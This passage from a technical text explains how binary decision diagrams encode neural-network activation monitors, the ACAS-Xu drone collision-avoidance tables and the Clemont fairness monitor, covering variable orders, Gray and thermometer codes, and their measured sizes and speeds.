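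Finer intervals also change what a given radius means. With one bit per neuron, radius 2 allows two neurons to switch on or off. With a thermometer code for eight intervals, it allows two neurons to move by one interval each, or one neuron to move by two. The radius therefore has to grow with the number of intervals to tolerate the same change in activation. For a single recorded pattern, going from 40 bits and radius 2 to 280 bits and radius 8 increases the diagram from 114 nodes to 2,448. That is still small, but building it takes 2,240 quantifications instead of 80, and the diagram's size for thousands of patterns is hard to predict.

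Davies and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a thermometer code for the coarse position and a Gray code for the position within each coarse block. For eight intervals, three thermometer bits can distinguish four blocks of two, and one further bit the two intervals in a block:

0000, 0001, 0011, 0010, 0110, 0111, 1111, 1110.

The codes for neighbouring intervals still differ in one bit, and those for the lowest and highest intervals differ in three. The 40-neuron monitor would need 160 variables instead of 280. However, the codes for intervals 0 and 3 also differ in only one bit, so a small Hamming distance does not always mean that two intervals are close. On longer codes, Davies and colleagues cut the number of bits by a factor of seven while losing 1% of the correlation between Hamming distance and true distance.

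One study tested thermometer, binary and Gray codes for integers in a small spiking neural network, whose neurons communicate by pulses. The trained network accepted numbers whose codes were within a certain Hamming distance of a trained number's code, and this rule matched its behaviour exactly in 93% of the conditions. The accepted numbers formed an unbroken range with the thermometer code but were scattered with the binary and Gray codes. A monitor that accepts patterns within a Hamming radius would behave the same way by construction.

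Longer codes can speed up computation. Lindvall Bulancea and colleagues designed controllers for cooling systems in buildings, using diagrams to store cells of possible temperatures. Their program starts with coarse cells and splits them where the controller needs more detail. They compared two codes for the cells. One numbers the cells with as few bits as possible. The other is longer because both halves of a split cell keep the original code and add a bit to tell them apart. With about 2,000 cells, the longer code was faster on all but one of the test systems, even when only the shorter code used reordering. It allocated about twice as many nodes, but total memory use rose by only 2% to 10%. Splitting cells selectively could also suit activation monitors, since some neurons may need eight intervals and others only two.

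### Ninety million states in thirty bits

Boniol and colleagues measured the effect of regularity and variable order on a much larger set than any monitor stores, though their diagrams encode inputs rather than activations. ACAS-Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, describes an encounter with another aircraft by six quantities: the time until the two lose vertical separation, the distance between them, two angles and two speeds. It rounds each quantity to a grid of 10 to 41 values, which gives 89,799,840 states. For each state, a table stores the scores of five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. There are five tables, one for each previous advisory.

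The diagrams represent each state with 30 bits, using Gray code for every quantity. For each advisory, the researchers built a diagram of the states to which the table assigns that advisory. They could leave out the largest of the five diagrams because it contains exactly the states that the other four do not. They combined those four into one diagram per table.

The diagram for one table had 902,180 nodes when the bits were kept in the table's order. Reordering them cut this by 46%, to 483,638. The general bound of one node per bit and state is 2.7 billion nodes. Even the larger diagram is far below this because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so large blocks of states need few tests.

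The original order lists all the bits of one quantity before those of the next. The new order starts with the two most significant bits of the distance, the angles and the speeds, and puts most of the finer bits later. All four bits for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation are near the bottom, which suggests that this quantity has little influence on the advisory. When the researchers repeated the reordering from the new order, the order hardly changed. They take this as a sign that it is close to optimal, but it only shows that the method could not improve its own result. They give no size for a diagram with ordinary binary codes, so the benefit of Gray code remains unmeasured.

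Each table takes up 944 megabytes, while the program code compiled from its diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes. Most of this difference comes from dropping the scores. Boniol and colleagues suggest 94 megabytes as a fairer baseline, which is about one byte per state. Three bits are enough to encode the five advisories, so a list of the recommended advisory for each state would take up about 34 megabytes. The compiled code is therefore 340 to 520 times smaller than the original tables, but only 12 to 19 times smaller than this list.

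That is still a substantial saving, with no loss of accuracy. Neural networks that approximate the same tables need half a megabyte per table, but five of them matched the table in only 57% to 70% of the states that require a turn.

Lookups are also fast, averaging 0.45 microseconds in the largest diagram on a desktop computer. Checking an image with the rebuilt 2019 monitor took almost 4,000 times as long, which is further evidence that its implementation was slow.

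The scores would be useful if the drone met several aircraft at once, because the system would then have to compare and combine scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Neighbouring states often have the same advisory but different scores, so storing scores would break up the blocks of identical outputs that keep the diagrams small.

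### Checking properties by intersection

Once the table is a diagram, a program can check a safety property with a few set operations. One property says that the system should advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft approaches from behind at a lower speed. To check it, the program takes these steps:

1. Build a diagram of all the states that meet the conditions. The other aircraft is no faster than the drone, almost directly behind it, on nearly the same heading and within a given range of distances.
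2. Build a diagram of the states in which the system advises anything other than "clear of conflict".
3. Intersect the two. If the result is empty, the property holds for every state in the table. Otherwise, any string in the result is a counterexample.

The property held for all five tables. Its first condition compares two speeds. A diagram can represent this comparison as easily as a fixed limit, but a box cannot represent it.

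Boniol and colleagues also checked ten properties that Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017 for the neural networks that approximate the tables. Nine apply to all five tables and one to a single table, which makes 46 checks. Ten checks failed, and each counterexample was a real entry in the original table. Six of the failures involve two properties that Katz and colleagues stated in terms of scores. The diagrams do not contain scores, so these six results depend on how the properties are restated.

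The same kind of check works on a stored set of activation patterns, but its result applies only to that set. For example, an empty intersection would prove that no recorded or added pattern has two particular neurons on together, but the network might still be able to produce such a pattern.

### Finding similar inputs with different outputs

Clemont, the tool in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, uses decision diagrams to monitor a network's decisions and warn when two similar inputs have received different outputs, for instance when a bank's system accepts one loan applicant and rejects another who is almost identical. Inputs count as similar if they differ by at most ε in every feature. For each new input, the monitor has to search a growing record of past ones.

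It first divides each feature into intervals of width ε, which assigns every input to a cell. One diagram stores the cells of all past inputs. Another contains all pairs of cells whose intervals are equal or adjacent in every feature. A separate dictionary records which inputs are in which cell. The monitor fixes the new input's cell in the second diagram, which leaves its neighbours, and intersects them with the stored cells. There are three possible results:

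| Stored cells among the neighbours | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| none | reports no similar past input |
| only the new input's own cell | returns every past input in that cell without further checks |
| at least one other cell | calculates the exact distance to each past input in these cells |

The search cannot miss a similar input. If two people's ages differ by at most one year and the intervals are one year wide, their ages fall in the same interval or in adjacent ones. Two people in the same interval are always similar. For people in adjacent intervals, the monitor has to compare the exact values, because ages 34.9 and 35.1 count as similar but 34.1 and 35.9 do not.

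With 24 features, a cell and its neighbours can number up to 282 billion. No program could look them up one by one for every decision, but a diagram can represent them all as one set. This monitor is one of the few that require set operations while the network is running.

A larger ε makes the diagrams smaller, because fewer intervals need fewer bits. If every feature ranges from 0 to 1, for example, an ε of 0.01 gives 100 intervals and seven bits, while 0.05 gives 20 intervals and five bits. With 24 features, this reduces the number of variables for one input from 168 to 120. However, more past inputs fall into neighbouring cells, so the monitor has to check more exact distances. The researchers observed both effects. As ε grew, the search first became faster and then slower.

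Many of these checks find nothing. For two values spread evenly over adjacent intervals, the chance that they are within ε of each other is one half. If two inputs are in adjacent intervals for ten features and in the same interval for the rest, the chance that they are within ε on every feature is about one in a thousand. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of resolution, because ε also determines which inputs count as similar. A monitor could keep ε fixed and use narrower intervals, but it would need more bits and have to search several intervals on each side.

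In a comparison of search methods on 10.5 million particle physics records, with 12 or 24 features, diagrams were fastest with few features and a large ε. In a test with 100,000 stored images, diagrams became the slowest method as the number of pixels grew. Each additional pixel adds several bits to the stored patterns and twice as many to the diagram of neighbouring cells. The images also differ so much that their patterns probably share few nodes. The other methods also take longer with more pixels, but they compare numbers directly, which computers do very efficiently.

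On the smaller datasets in the fairness tests, with 1,000 to 48,800 people, comparing each new input with every past one was fastest. The diagrams took 0.7 to 5.4 milliseconds per decision, which is still fast enough for many uses.

Splitting the features into groups makes diagrams practical for larger numbers of features. Two inputs are similar only if they are similar in every group, so each processor can search a single group, which has fewer variables. The monitor then keeps the past inputs that appear in all the results. But if the groups are too small, too many past inputs match in each one, and combining the results takes longer. The best number of processors therefore depended on the number of features.

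### What carries over to activations

Recorded activation patterns are unlikely to compress as well as the drone tables. A table contains every state in a region, whereas a monitor has only isolated samples, at most 60,000 among 10^24 cells in the two-bit example. Where a sample's neighbouring cells are empty, the diagram has to test nearly every bit to exclude them. Gray code also helps little here, because it saves nodes only when neighbouring cells are both in the set. Perturbation bounds turn each sample into a small solid block of cells, so Gray code should save more nodes in a monitor that uses these bounds than in one that records exact patterns.

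Reordering should still help, since it requires no particular structure, but the 46% reduction for one drone table doesn't indicate how much it would help with activations. Neurons that are nearly always on together are good candidates for adjacent positions in the order, like the pairs in the earlier example.

The coarse-to-fine order from the drone tables is also useful in a monitor with binary or Gray codes. If the first bits of all neurons come before all the second bits, the upper part of the diagram describes which neurons are above their middle thresholds, and the lower part adds the finer intervals. A developer who finds that the fine monitor warns too often can replace every node in the lower part with terminal 1, which lets the second bits take any value. The result is exactly the set that a one-bit monitor with the middle thresholds would have recorded. Going from coarse to fine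 requires the training data again. The order may also make the diagram larger, because the diagram has to keep track of the coarse values of all 40 neurons before it tests the fine ones, so the developer should compare its size with that of other orders.

With Clemont's combination of coarse cells and exact distances, an activation monitor might also not need to use a single resolution. A diagram would find the coarse cells near a new activation vector, and a list would hold the real-valued vectors for an exact comparison. However, the results on images suggest that the diagram would be slow for a layer of 40 or more neurons, and scanning a list of 60,000 vectors is already fast. The method would make more sense for a few selected neurons and many millions of recorded vectors.

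Splitting the neurons into groups is easier, but it changes what the monitor accepts unless the monitor also keeps track of individual training images, as Clemont does for past inputs. Suppose one diagram stores the patterns of neurons 1 to 20 and another stores those of neurons 21 to 40. A new pattern passes if each half is in its diagram, even if the two halves come from different training images. If one training image has the pattern A followed by B and another has C followed by D, the monitor also accepts A followed by D. The diagrams become smaller and familiar images trigger fewer warnings, but the monitor cannot detect an unusual combination of two familiar halves.
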